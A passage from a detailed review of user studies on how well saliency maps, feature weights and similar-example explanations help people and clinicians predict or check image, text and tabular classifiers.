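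The maps mainly helped people predict the network's mistakes, so their benefit probably didn't come from making people say "yes" more often. People with maps correctly predicted 43.8% of the misses, and the published averages imply about 30% for people without maps. Both groups scored about 80% on correct detections. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they did not fully balance the order of the photographs, so comparisons between types of outcome are tentative.

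The maps had a larger effect on what people thought the network used. Features a map could mark, such as ears or legs, made up 83.9% of those that people with maps listed as important, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. The maps could mislead people if the network is responding to brightness or contrast, which a map can't mark.

Every participant in the study saw the nearest training examples, so it measured what saliency maps add to those examples, not how the two compare. For the same reason, we can't tell whether the examples helped at all.

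### Learning with maps and predicting without them

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) separated learning from testing. In each of three rounds, Mechanical Turk workers studied five photographs with the network's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new ones. Most groups saw a saliency map with each photograph while learning, but nobody saw maps for the test photographs. Participants could look back at the photographs they had studied, so the test did not depend on memory. They never saw the true labels.

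Each of three tasks had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw different kinds of saliency map, and one saw no map. The eighth was a control group that saw maps marking whatever was visually striking in the photograph. Like the salient-object heatmaps in Nguyen and colleagues' 2021 study, these maps were made without using the network.

In the first task, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network told two plant families apart by their leaves. The researchers chose these families because leaf shape does not separate them. In the third, ResNet-50 classified red foxes and kit foxes, two similar animals that it often confused. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the network's labels were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help participants predict the labels. The table gives each group's accuracy, averaged over the three rounds.

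| Map shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Visually striking regions | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a photograph, and Occlusion covers one patch at a time and measures how the output changes. A sixth map, the gradient multiplied by the input, was never significantly better than no map.

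Colin and colleagues score each method by its utility, which is the accuracy of people who learned with it divided by the accuracy of people who learned without maps, combined over the three rounds. A utility of 1 means the maps made no difference. Grad-CAM's utility on huskies and wolves is about 82.5/61.6, or 1.34.

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map on huskies and wolves, as were the gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on leaves. None of the maps helped significantly on foxes. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped on two tasks. Grad-CAM helped by far the most on huskies but had the lowest accuracy on foxes.

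The researchers suggest that maps help when it is enough to know which part of the image the network used. A map that marks the snow makes it fairly easy to predict the next label, but a map that marks a fox's ears doesn't show which property of the ears separates a red fox from a kit fox. To test this, they automatically measured how similar the marked regions looked in the two classes. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped. This fits the explanation, but they tested only three tasks, and foxes and huskies differ in many other ways.

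Fel (2024) also concludes, in *Sparks of Explainability*, that maps are enough to find simple biases but fail in more complex cases. He was one of the lead researchers on the 2021 study, so this is not independent confirmation.

Maps that did better on deletion tests, which measure faithfulness, were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less. A map can therefore reflect the network accurately, at least by this measure, without helping people predict what the network will do.

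The control group provides only weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' other conclusion, that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Compared with people who saw no maps, those with the control maps did worse on huskies and foxes but slightly better on leaves, and the researchers report no significant difference between the two groups. The control is more useful for showing that the real maps' benefits on the first two tasks did not come just from having something extra to look at.

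No group saw nearest training examples, but even the people without maps studied 15 photographs with the network's labels, which is a simple form of explanation by example. Their accuracy on leaves rose from 70.1% in the first round to 78.6% in the third. The study therefore compared examples alone with examples plus maps, so "no explanation" is a slightly misleading name for its baseline.

### Maps and examples in separate groups

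Folke and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They divided 160 people into four groups of 40, which saw no explanation, saliency maps, training examples, or both. Participants predicted which of two labels a ResNet-50 had chosen, as in the study by Yang and colleagues from the same research group.

The 89 questions covered photographs that the network had labelled correctly, ordinary photographs that it had mislabelled, and natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but a network confidently gets wrong. For example, the network labelled one accordion a breastplate.

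Both studies chose their examples by Bayesian Teaching, which looks for the examples most likely to lead a learner to the right conclusion, here the network's label. The learner is a simplified model of the participant. Folke and colleagues drew sets of four training images at random, two from each category, and trained the learner on each set. They used the first set that made the learner give the network's label a probability above 0.8. These images need not look much like the photograph, whereas nearest neighbours usually do.

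The researchers report their results as coefficients of a logistic regression, which add up to a score $s$. The probability of a correct prediction is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

For natural adversarial images, the score is −1.06 without an explanation. Maps add 1.01, which brings the score to −0.05 and raises the probability from 26% to $1/(1+e^{0.05})$, or 49%. The table gives the probabilities for every group, calculated the same way for a typical participant and category.

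| Shown | Right labels | Wrong labels, ordinary photographs | Wrong labels, natural adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Maps and examples | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Maps helped people foresee the network's mistakes more than examples did, and they did less harm when the network was right. On adversarial images, the maps' benefit was a little over twice that of the examples (coefficients of 1.01 and 0.46), though Folke and colleagues describe it as about four times as large. The difference between the coefficients is more than three times its standard error. Adding examples to maps brought no further benefit.

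On ordinary photographs, maps would improve predictions overall if the network were right less than about 86% of the time, while examples would do so only if it were right less than about a third of the time. Seeing two images from the alternative category may have made people doubt labels they would otherwise have predicted correctly, though the study did not test this.

Maps may have had an advantage because participants saw a map of the photograph they were judging. For the barn photograph in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the map put more weight on the weathervane than on the building, which suggested the label "flagpole". The training examples could only show what barns and flagpoles generally look like, which most people already know.

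Yang and colleagues report a different pattern for examples in their full experiment, which had 631 participants and varied maps, examples and category names separately. Maps raised participants' odds of correctly predicting the network's answer by about half when the network was wrong and lowered them by about 40% when it was right. Examples made no significant difference on average, but when the network was right, examples that the method selected as helpful roughly doubled the odds compared with random ones. They had no significant effect when the network was wrong. Examples were most useful when the network was right about categories that participants did not know well.

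The researchers also asked people to choose between sets of examples. Participants slightly preferred the helpful sets to random ones and strongly preferred them to misleading ones. In this case preference did match usefulness, but only for predicting the network's correct labels. The preferred sets did not help people foresee its mistakes.

### Training images chosen for a particular viewer

Bayesian Teaching uses the same model of the learner for everyone. In *I-CEE*, Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) propose choosing training images to suit what each person already knows. Suppose a network sorts objects by colour and shape, but a viewer notices only colour. The viewer will confuse red cubes with red cylinders, and more examples contrasting red with orange won't help.

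I-CEE first extracts a set of concepts from the network's activations. The user then labels some images, and the method estimates how much weight that user gives to each concept. This produces a model $g$ of the user, which can estimate how likely the user is to choose the network's label $y$ for an image $x$, with or without a saliency map $e$. I-CEE picks the training images with the largest values of

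$$g(y\mid x)-g(y\mid x,e)$$

These are the images where the map most reduces the modelled user's confidence in the network's label. The idea comes from education research, which has found that people learn most from correcting mistakes they were confident about.

Rong and colleagues tested I-CEE on 100 people, half of whom saw images chosen by I-CEE and half by Bayesian Teaching. Each person studied 20 training images with saliency maps, then predicted the network's labels for 15 new images from four classes. I-CEE improved accuracy by 11.5% over Bayesian Teaching on traffic signs (p = 0.007), but there was no significant difference on birds. For the six birds that the network mislabelled, people scored 46.3% with I-CEE and 40.3% with Bayesian Teaching, but the researchers report no significance test.

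The study did not really test whether tailoring the images to each person helps. The researchers first had everyone study images as if there were only two classes, to make them think like a predefined simulated user. They then chose the I-CEE images for that simulated user. People may have done better with I-CEE on traffic signs because its images covered all four classes, while Bayesian Teaching mostly showed features that separated two. A group that saw a balanced random selection would have helped settle this.

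I-CEE does not compare maps with neighbours either, since both groups saw examples with maps and no group saw nearest neighbours or went without explanations. Some participants found the maps for traffic signs unhelpful because they always marked a circle over the sign. People probably learned more about the signs from the images than from the maps.

### Sixty-eight studies of saliency maps

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which compared maps with a baseline without explanations. She reports that 26 of the 47 (55.3%) found a benefit, 33 (70.2%) found a null effect and 14 (29.8%) found worse performance, with some studies counted in more than one group.

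The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study can belong to several groups. The experiment by Folke and colleagues, for instance, found that explanations helped when the network was wrong and hurt when it was right. A study may also find that one kind of map helps and another doesn't, or that maps improve accuracy in one condition and make no difference in another. Since 26 and 33 add up to 59, at least 12 of the 47 studies must have found both a benefit and a null effect.

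These figures don't show how often maps help, because a study with one benefit and five null results counts once in each group, and a large effect counts the same as a small one. Müller therefore warns against reading too much into the percentages. Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of how people performed, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

#### Tasks about the AI and tasks about the image

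Müller groups the 68 studies by what participants had to do, which makes the results easier to understand. In 54.4% of the studies, the task was about the AI, such as predicting its output or finding a bias. In 39.7%, it was about the image, such as naming the bird in a photograph. The other 5.9% used both kinds of task.

Saliency maps helped more often with tasks about the AI, usually when the AI was wrong. The evidence is most consistent that they help people find biases, as with the huskies and wolves. Maps also helped people learn how a network separates classes that they find hard to tell apart themselves, as with the leaves. They did not help people understand why a network confuses two classes that look alike.

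For tasks about the image, Müller finds no convincing evidence that maps help people classify everyday objects, and little evidence that they help with difficult ones. The main exception is teaching, where studies by Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) found that people who saw maps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test. The benefits in tasks about the image were limited to cases where the AI was right.

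The division between tasks about the image and tasks about the AI is sometimes arbitrary, as Müller acknowledges. Deciding whether a word matches part of an image counts as a task about the image, while deciding whether to accept an AI's label for that part counts as a task about the AI, although participants do almost the same thing in both. What a task requires people to know may be a better guide to whether explanations help. Colin and colleagues gave people the same instructions in all three experiments, but the maps helped only in the two where location was informative.

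Müller also found that deliberately distorted maps rarely made people perform worse. When performance didn't drop, people could hardly have been relying on the map for accurate information about the network. She suggests that many of the tasks didn't require knowing which parts of the image the network used.

#### Maps compared with other explanations

Ordinary saliency maps did worse in 76.0% of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or other kinds of explanation. These alternatives included improved maps and combinations of maps with other explanations, so the figure doesn't show how often training examples do better.

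Müller discusses seven publications that compared saliency maps with similar images, prototypes or related explanations. The maps did worse in most of them, including for classifying images (Nguyen et al., 2021), understanding which features mattered (Khadivpour et al., 2022) and finding biases (Fel et al., 2023). This summary oversimplifies Nguyen and colleagues' study, in which the examples' advantage did not extend to dog breeds.

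Maps did better than examples in a few situations. Cau and colleagues (2023) found that people were more accurate with maps when the AI was confident but wrong, and Yang and colleagues found that maps were more useful for mistakes on familiar categories. Folke and colleagues used adversarial images, which meet both conditions because the network is confident and wrong about familiar objects, so it is not surprising that maps did better there.

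Müller adds that researchers often design such studies to show the benefits of a new method, with ordinary saliency maps as the baseline. Maps might lose less often in neutral comparisons. She also excluded studies that used only examples, so her review can't show how much examples help compared with no explanation.

The review also excludes studies that only asked which explanation people preferred, so it provides no evidence for or against the 2020 vote. Müller left these out, citing Buçinca and colleagues (2020), who found that the better of two explanation methods can depend on whether researchers ask people for their opinion or measure their performance.

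## Comparisons on text and tables

In the 2020 vote, LIME had the highest preference rate on tweets, 70.4%, perhaps because it could mark whole words. It might also do well on tables, because a column such as "age" is as meaningful as a word, and people have to read similar training examples instead of recognising them at a glance.

Tests of what people can do with the explanations give less consistent results. Similar cases helped people more than feature weights (a score for each word or column, as in LIME and SHAP) in a study of house values and in another of incomes and biographies. On fake hotel reviews, similar cases helped no more than feature weights, and perhaps slightly less.

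### What makes two houses or two biographies similar

With tables, the choice of distance is awkward because the columns have different units and the model may ignore some of them. Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *LEAFAGE*, give the example of a classifier that judges a house's value by its living area and ignores its age. Their method fits a linear model to training cases near the closest case with the opposite prediction. It then uses the linear model's weights $w$ to measure how far a training case $t$ is from the case $z$ being explained:

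$$b(t)=|w\cdot t-w\cdot z|\times\lVert t-z\rVert$$

Suppose $w$ is 1 for area and 0 for age. House A differs from $z$ by 2 units in area and has the same age, while house B differs by 0.5 in area and 3 in age. A is closer in straight-line distance (2 compared with 3.04), but LEAFAGE picks B because 0.5 × 3.04 = 1.52 is less than 2 × 2 = 4. This choice fits the classifier better, but a viewer may wonder why a house of such a different age counts as similar.

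Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found neighbours by straight-line distance between the inputs. For biographies, they represented each text by the words it contained, ignoring their order. Like a search by raw pixels, this method would return the same neighbours whatever the model.

### Predicting the model's output

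Adhikari and colleagues tested LEAFAGE on 86 Mechanical Turk workers. For each of 40 houses, participants saw whether a model had predicted a high or low value, then predicted the model's output for a similar house. The model's predictions came with a bar chart of feature weights, tables of the most similar high-value and low-value houses, both, or neither. The counts below come from Adhikari (2018), *Example and Feature importance-based Explanations for Black-box Machine Learning Models*, which describes the same experiment. The ratings show how strongly participants agreed that they understood the prediction.

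| Shown with the prediction | Model's output predicted correctly | "I do not know" | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 722 of 860 (84.0%) | 49 | 3.66 |
| Feature weights | 620 of 860 (72.1%) | 67 | 3.92 |
| Similar houses | 759 of 860 (88.3%) | 13 | 4.07 |
| Both | 736 of 860 (85.6%) | 23 | 4.13 |

People did significantly worse with feature weights than with any other display, including no explanation. They did not do significantly better with similar houses than with no explanation (p = 0.012, against a threshold of 0.0083 after correcting for six comparisons).

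The weights may not explain all of the drop in correct answers. Every participant saw the same houses with the same displays, so each display was tested on a different ten houses. People gave 102 fewer correct answers with weights than with nothing, and each house received 86 answers, so one or two unusually hard houses could have produced the whole gap. The significance tests don't account for this because they treat the 3,440 answers as independent.

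However, participants' comments suggest a problem with the weights. They found it hard to tell at what point a feature would change the prediction. A bar chart can show that living area matters without showing how large a high-value house has to be, whereas a table of high-value and low-value houses gives a rough idea. Some participants found those tables cluttered, and some who saw both displays looked at only one.

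The test was also easy to pass without understanding the model. The researchers had removed all houses priced between 150,000 and 200,000 dollars, and 86% of participants had looked into buying a house. Adhikari suspects people could guess the value without an explanation.

#### Film reviews and census records

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) prevented this kind of guessing by making half of the models' predictions wrong. They collected 2,166 responses from undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars.

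In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. Hase and Bansal didn't provide explanations for the new cases, so that the explanations couldn't reveal the answers.

Participants also did a counterfactual simulation test. They saw a case and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output for an edited copy. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with it.

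The study compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchor. A prototype method showed the most similar prototype and the features that made it similar. A decision-boundary method edited the input step by step until the prediction changed, and a composite display combined all four. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The columns for text and tabular data combine both kinds of test, and the other two columns combine text and tabular data.

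| Method | Text | Tables | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only LIME's change on tables (p = 0.014) and the prototypes' change in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032) were significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result on average, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The estimates are also imprecise. LIME's 95% interval on text runs from about −9 to +11 points, so a useful benefit there remains possible.

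The study also does not compare LIME with nearest training examples on the same model. The prototype method is a separate network that classifies each input by its closest prototype, so people who saw prototypes were predicting the outputs of a different model. The prototype display also included feature weights.

Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the input. In the forward test, participants could not look back at the 16 cases they had studied, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. This probably makes examples less useful to a greater degree than a short list of weights, because examples contain more to remember.

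In one example, a similar review did little to explain why an edit changed the model's output. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. The edit made the film "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the output became negative. The prototype for the original was a favourable review of another film, with no important words marked. LIME was no more helpful, since it gave very small weights to the words that changed. After seeing explanations, people got 7 of 13 answers right, and no method made them more accurate than before.

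#### Tables without column names

LIME's benefit on census records may have depended on people already knowing how education or working hours affect income. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent people from using such knowledge by renaming the five columns of a Boston housing table F1 to F5. They did this because people in a trial had relied on their beliefs about things like crime rates instead of reading the explanations. A network sorted the houses into low, medium and high prices.

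The 46 participants had experience in machine learning or data science, and each saw either LIME or SHAP. The two groups' scores on questions about how the columns affected predictions did not differ significantly (11.42 for LIME and 13.73 for SHAP, p = 0.12). SHAP users' average score fell from 8.18 to 5.55 on a house the network was less sure about.

Participants also predicted the network's output for two houses that it had misclassified. They were right in 20 of 48 answers with LIME (42%) and 15 of 44 with SHAP (34%). Random guessing among the three classes would give 33%. After the researchers added examples of misclassified and counterfactual houses, with explanations, accuracy rose to 65% with LIME and 52% with SHAP. The added examples may have shown people where the network's prediction changes, but the two test houses and the questions stayed the same. A group that repeated the questions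 without the new examples would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

The displays caused some of the difficulty. SHAP's plots changed scale from one house to the next, so a tiny contribution could appear as a long bar. LIME gave different ranges for the same column in houses with the same label, which participants found inconsistent.

### The best-rated explanation made predictions worse

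LIME did more harm in a study of detectors that judge whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. For *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) recruited 36 people with a computer science background. Each person saw one explanation method in a forward simulation test modelled on Hase and Bansal's.

| Method | Accuracy before explanations | Accuracy after | Rating for showing why the detector decided (out of 5) |
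|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |

With LIME, accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points, or 13.12% of its starting value (p = 0.006). The small gains with SHAP and Anchor were not significant. Yet participants rated LIME highest on all three questions about usefulness, including whether it would help them in the next round of predictions.

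Participants may have learned the wrong words from LIME's explanations. To check the explanations' faithfulness, Schoenegger and colleagues mixed sentences by people and by ChatGPT in one document. If the detector labelled the document "machine", the word with the highest weight should have come from a machine-written sentence. This was true for 69.2% of SHAP's explanations and 54.6% of LIME's, compared with 56.5% for random weights. Repeated runs of LIME on the same document also agreed only slightly better than chance.

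In a deletion test, removing the ten words that SHAP or LIME ranked highest reduced the detectors' accuracy no more than removing ten random words did. SHAP's better score on the mixed documents is therefore not enough to show that its explanations were faithful in general.

The researchers suspect that the length of the explanations also mattered, since LIME showed only the ten most influential words while SHAP scored every word. Ten words are easier to remember and can look like a rule. With film reviews, a reader would notice a positive weight on "awful", but most people don't know which words are typical of ChatGPT, so they can't easily tell a sensible list from an arbitrary one.

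Tiredness alone probably doesn't explain the fall, because people who saw SHAP and Anchor explanations did not get worse. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because only 12 people saw LIME if the groups were equal in size, and the significance test treats each person's several answers as independent. No group saw similar documents as explanations, so the study doesn't show that examples would have done better.

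### Using explanations to make a decision

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had made up the deceptive ones. Each display was shown to 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for correct answers.

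The model was 87% accurate. Its feature-weight display shaded the ten most heavily weighted words without showing which label they supported. The example display showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive review from the training data.

| Shown with the review | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Model's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
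| Label and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without the model's label, shaded words helped slightly but significantly, while similar reviews did not help significantly. The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.069). With the label, shaded words led similar reviews by 2.8 points, which would give a p value of about 0.08 even if all 1,600 answers in each group were independent. The results therefore lean towards feature weights but do not show that they are better.

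Lai and Tan think examples had little effect on their own because people find it hard to judge how similar two texts are and have two more reviews to read. Two reviews can also be similar in ways unrelated to deception. For example, both may praise the pool and the view, though only one writer stayed at the hotel.

Shading words may have helped partly because participants had seen examples first. Every participant began with three training reviews, one of which was deceptive and had many shaded uses of "my". One participant described looking for the same pattern in later reviews. The researchers suggest that the shading might not have helped at all without those training reviews.

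#### Following the model more often

With the label, much of the gain could have come from people simply trusting the model more. Suppose someone follows it on a share $t$ of the reviews, whether it is right or wrong. With a model that is 87% accurate, that person's accuracy is

$$0.87t+0.13(1-t)=0.13+0.74t$$

People shown shaded words followed the model 78.7% of the time, for which the formula gives an accuracy of 71.2%. Their actual accuracy was 72.5%, so telling good predictions from bad ones added only about one point.

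Lai and Tan also tried shading random words. People then followed the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more than with the label alone. By the same formula, this would give an accuracy of about 67%, compared with 61.9% with the label alone. A meaningless explanation can therefore improve decisions if the model is much better than the person, as it was here, but the same extra trust in a poor model would make them worse.

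#### Incomes and biographies

Chen and colleagues chose 16 cases, 6 of which the model got wrong, so that such trust would often lead to wrong answers. Their 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, either judged whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars or guessed someone's profession from a short biography. They first judged the 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's predictions, eight with LIME and eight with the two nearest training cases.

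People did no better with LIME than alone, and LIME increased over-reliance on the model. Nearest training examples reduced over-reliance and improved decisions compared with LIME. People shown these examples did better than either people or the model alone.

Beating the model was easier on these cases, though, because it was right on only 62.5% of them, compared with 80.8% of incomes and 75.4% of biographies in ordinary test data. As in Nguyen and colleagues' 2021 study, a test with so many wrong predictions favours displays that make people doubt the model more.

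The researchers asked participants to think aloud, which gives some idea of why LIME did badly. On biographies, LIME coloured words in the text itself. One participant described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading further, and another complained that the colours made them "think less". Participants shown the nearest training examples could read the biography first and ignore the examples if they were already sure. They also used the examples to work out which features mattered and to tell when a prediction might be unreliable.

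### Why the examples helped on some tasks

The kind of data doesn't fully explain the results, because Chen and colleagues used both a table and text. But their study had about 13 people on each task, too few to establish how well examples work on biographies alone.

The labels of the examples may matter more. Chen and colleagues showed the two nearest cases, whatever their true labels, along with the model's predictions for them. If the model predicted that someone was a teacher but both neighbours were psychologists, this was evidence against the prediction. Copying a neighbour's true label would have given the right answer for about 60% of the biographies, compared with 20% for guessing among the five professions.

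Lai and Tan always showed one genuine and one deceptive review, so participants could not infer the answer from the labels alone. They had to decide which review was the better match, which people find hard with text. LEAFAGE also showed cases from both classes, but its participants could compare five columns of numbers for each house.

This may also help explain why Wang and Yin (2021), according to Chen and colleagues, found examples worse than feature weights at helping people rely on a model only when it was right. Wang and Yin also deliberately looked for examples with different true labels. Their tasks and displays differed in other ways too, so the labels are only one possible reason.

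Showing examples from several classes helped people reject wrong labels for birds in the study by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, but people can compare two birds by looking at them. A study could test whether text is different by showing one group the two most similar hotel reviews, whatever their labels, and another group one genuine and one deceptive review. If the labels are what matters, the first group should make better decisions even without the model's prediction.

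## Studies with clinicians

Clinicians looking at medical images can check an explanation against their own knowledge, whereas the lay people who judged dog breeds had little to check it against. Unlike the machine-learning researchers whom Nguyen and colleagues tested, clinicians are experts on the images rather than on the network. They might therefore get more out of a heatmap or be harder to mislead with a similar case.

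So far, clinicians have reacted much as lay people did. They rate heatmaps as understandable and trust a model more when it provides them, but in the stronger studies heatmaps rarely improved diagnosis. Showing similar cases raised accuracy slightly in one study and greatly in another, though readers in the second study could have copied the labels on the cases.

### Fifty-one mostly small studies

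*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. Thirty-seven used attribution methods, which score parts of the input and include saliency maps, LIME and SHAP. Eleven used example-based explanations, and six used clinical concepts such as anatomical landmarks. Some studies used more than one kind.

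Thirty-three of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers rated only 8 studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because many were small. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, however careful its design, and any with 10 to 19 as at least moderate risk. Their counts for the three risk levels add up to 52 instead of 51, but the error is too small to affect the overall result.

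Of the studies that measured each outcome directly, 25 of 33 reported that explanations benefited understanding, 24 of 33 trust and 23 of 34 clinical decisions. But only six studies tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of those found that they did.

The figure for decisions overstates the benefit of the explanations because it includes gains that came from the AI's prediction. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. Ud Din and colleagues count the whole 6-point rise among the positive results, although the maps added only 0.8 points, which was not a significant gain.

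If every surgeon read every scan, there were 875 readings, and the gain of 0.8 points is about 7 of them. The review also reports that 31% of the changes surgeons made because of the maps were wrong. If the other 69% corrected mistakes, the net gain was 38% of the changes (69 minus 31), and the maps changed only about 18 readings (7/0.38), so the surgeons nearly always kept the answer they had given with the prediction alone.

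### Heatmaps in use

Ud Din and colleagues also report that 45 emergency physicians routinely reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 did not change their diagnoses when they received an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps. This is weaker evidence about heatmaps than the neurosurgeons' result because it doesn't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the predictions. Ud Din and colleagues call this study the only real-world deployment in their review, but they list three others at the same level. One of those also used Grad-CAM and found significantly better diagnosis across three centres.

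In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians saw an AI's output with increasingly detailed explanations, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location. They found the detailed versions harder to understand and made less accurate diagnoses with them than with the AI's output alone, but their trust did not change.

In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps also failed to reduce over-reliance on the AI when it was wrong, with or without added numbers. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main analysis because its researchers had designed the explanations by hand. It therefore tests whether radiologists use such a display to catch errors, not whether a particular method produces accurate maps. In an eye-tracking study, physicians looked at the explanations no more often when the AI's advice was unsafe, which may help explain the result.

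### Clinicians' own estimates of what they understand

Heatmaps score much better in surveys. In one, 97 clinicians from several specialties rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, another systematic review, found that four of seven medical imaging studies linked explanations to greater trust.

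But Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 27 ophthalmologists, tested on six kinds of AI output, often understood less than they thought. Lay people in the HIVE study also lowered their ratings of their own understanding after seeing their scores. Many of the review's favourable results for understanding come from rating scales, so they may mostly show that an explanation looked clear.

### Dermatologists who wanted to see the lesion

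Heatmaps can also hide details that a doctor needs to see. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, consulted two dermatologists while designing a system that tells melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles). Both found that heatmaps obscured the lesion, so they had to keep switching between the heatmap and the plain image. This was advice from two people, not a result of the study that followed, but it is a serious practical objection because a diagnosis of melanoma can depend on grey patches or small black dots that the overlay covers.

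The researchers outlined the important regions and named the feature that the system had found there. The system diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two features of melanoma, so it used the named features to reach its diagnosis.

In the main study, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, diagnosed 15 images each. Most did so three times, at least two weeks apart, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and explanation. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on nevi) was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with the explanation added. The last increase was not significant (p = 0.34). The AI scored 81% on its test images, so on average the clinicians would probably have done better by always following it.

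With explanations, the clinicians were still about 12% more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the AI about 18% more. They accepted 67.9% of its wrong diagnoses when it gave explanations and 63.0% when it didn't, although this difference could be due to chance. All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain part of these increases.

When the clinicians and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, the clinicians trusted the AI more if its explanation named the features they had picked themselves (correlation 0.23). This fits a reviewer's suspicion about the 2020 vote, that people favour explanations they already agree with. But for nevi the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). Chanda and colleagues think this is because the system often gave a reason that many clinicians did not accept.

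### What the review counts as an example

Ud Din and colleagues conclude in their review that example-based explanations had the most consistently positive results, but their category is broad. Their table of methods lists counterfactuals, influence functions and prototypes as example-based explanations and has no entry for similar cases.

Its strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which 118 people saw either saliency maps from LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation, or counterfactuals that a generative network made by altering the medical image. People who saw counterfactuals reported more trust and satisfaction, and showed better understanding, than those who saw saliency maps.

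These participants were not medical experts, but they make up about one in seven of the 861 people counted as clinicians in the review. They also saw artificial images instead of other patients' cases. The experiment supports counterfactuals for lay people, but it is not evidence that doctors diagnose better with nearest training examples.

In another favourable study, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust matched the AI's reliability better. This may be a good way to make doctors consider an alternative, but the study tested showing both sides, and a search for the nearest cases does that only if it covers several diagnoses.

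In the study from the review that came closest to testing nearest training examples, 16 readers saw similar cases instead of heatmaps. Their diagnostic accuracy rose significantly, from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most. The result is promising but needs repeating because the study had so few readers.

Results for prototypes are also less consistent than the review by Ud Din and colleagues suggests. Six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with a model's prediction alone, with scores for the nodule's attributes, or with both the scores and prototypes. According to *Proto-Caps*, a paper about the model, the explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the model was right and more likely to misdiagnose when it was wrong. Lay people shown nearest examples of dog breeds had the same problem. Ud Din and colleagues discuss the radiologist study among the failures of attribution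 methods, although their table lists it under prototypes.

### Six labelled neighbours for each skin lesion

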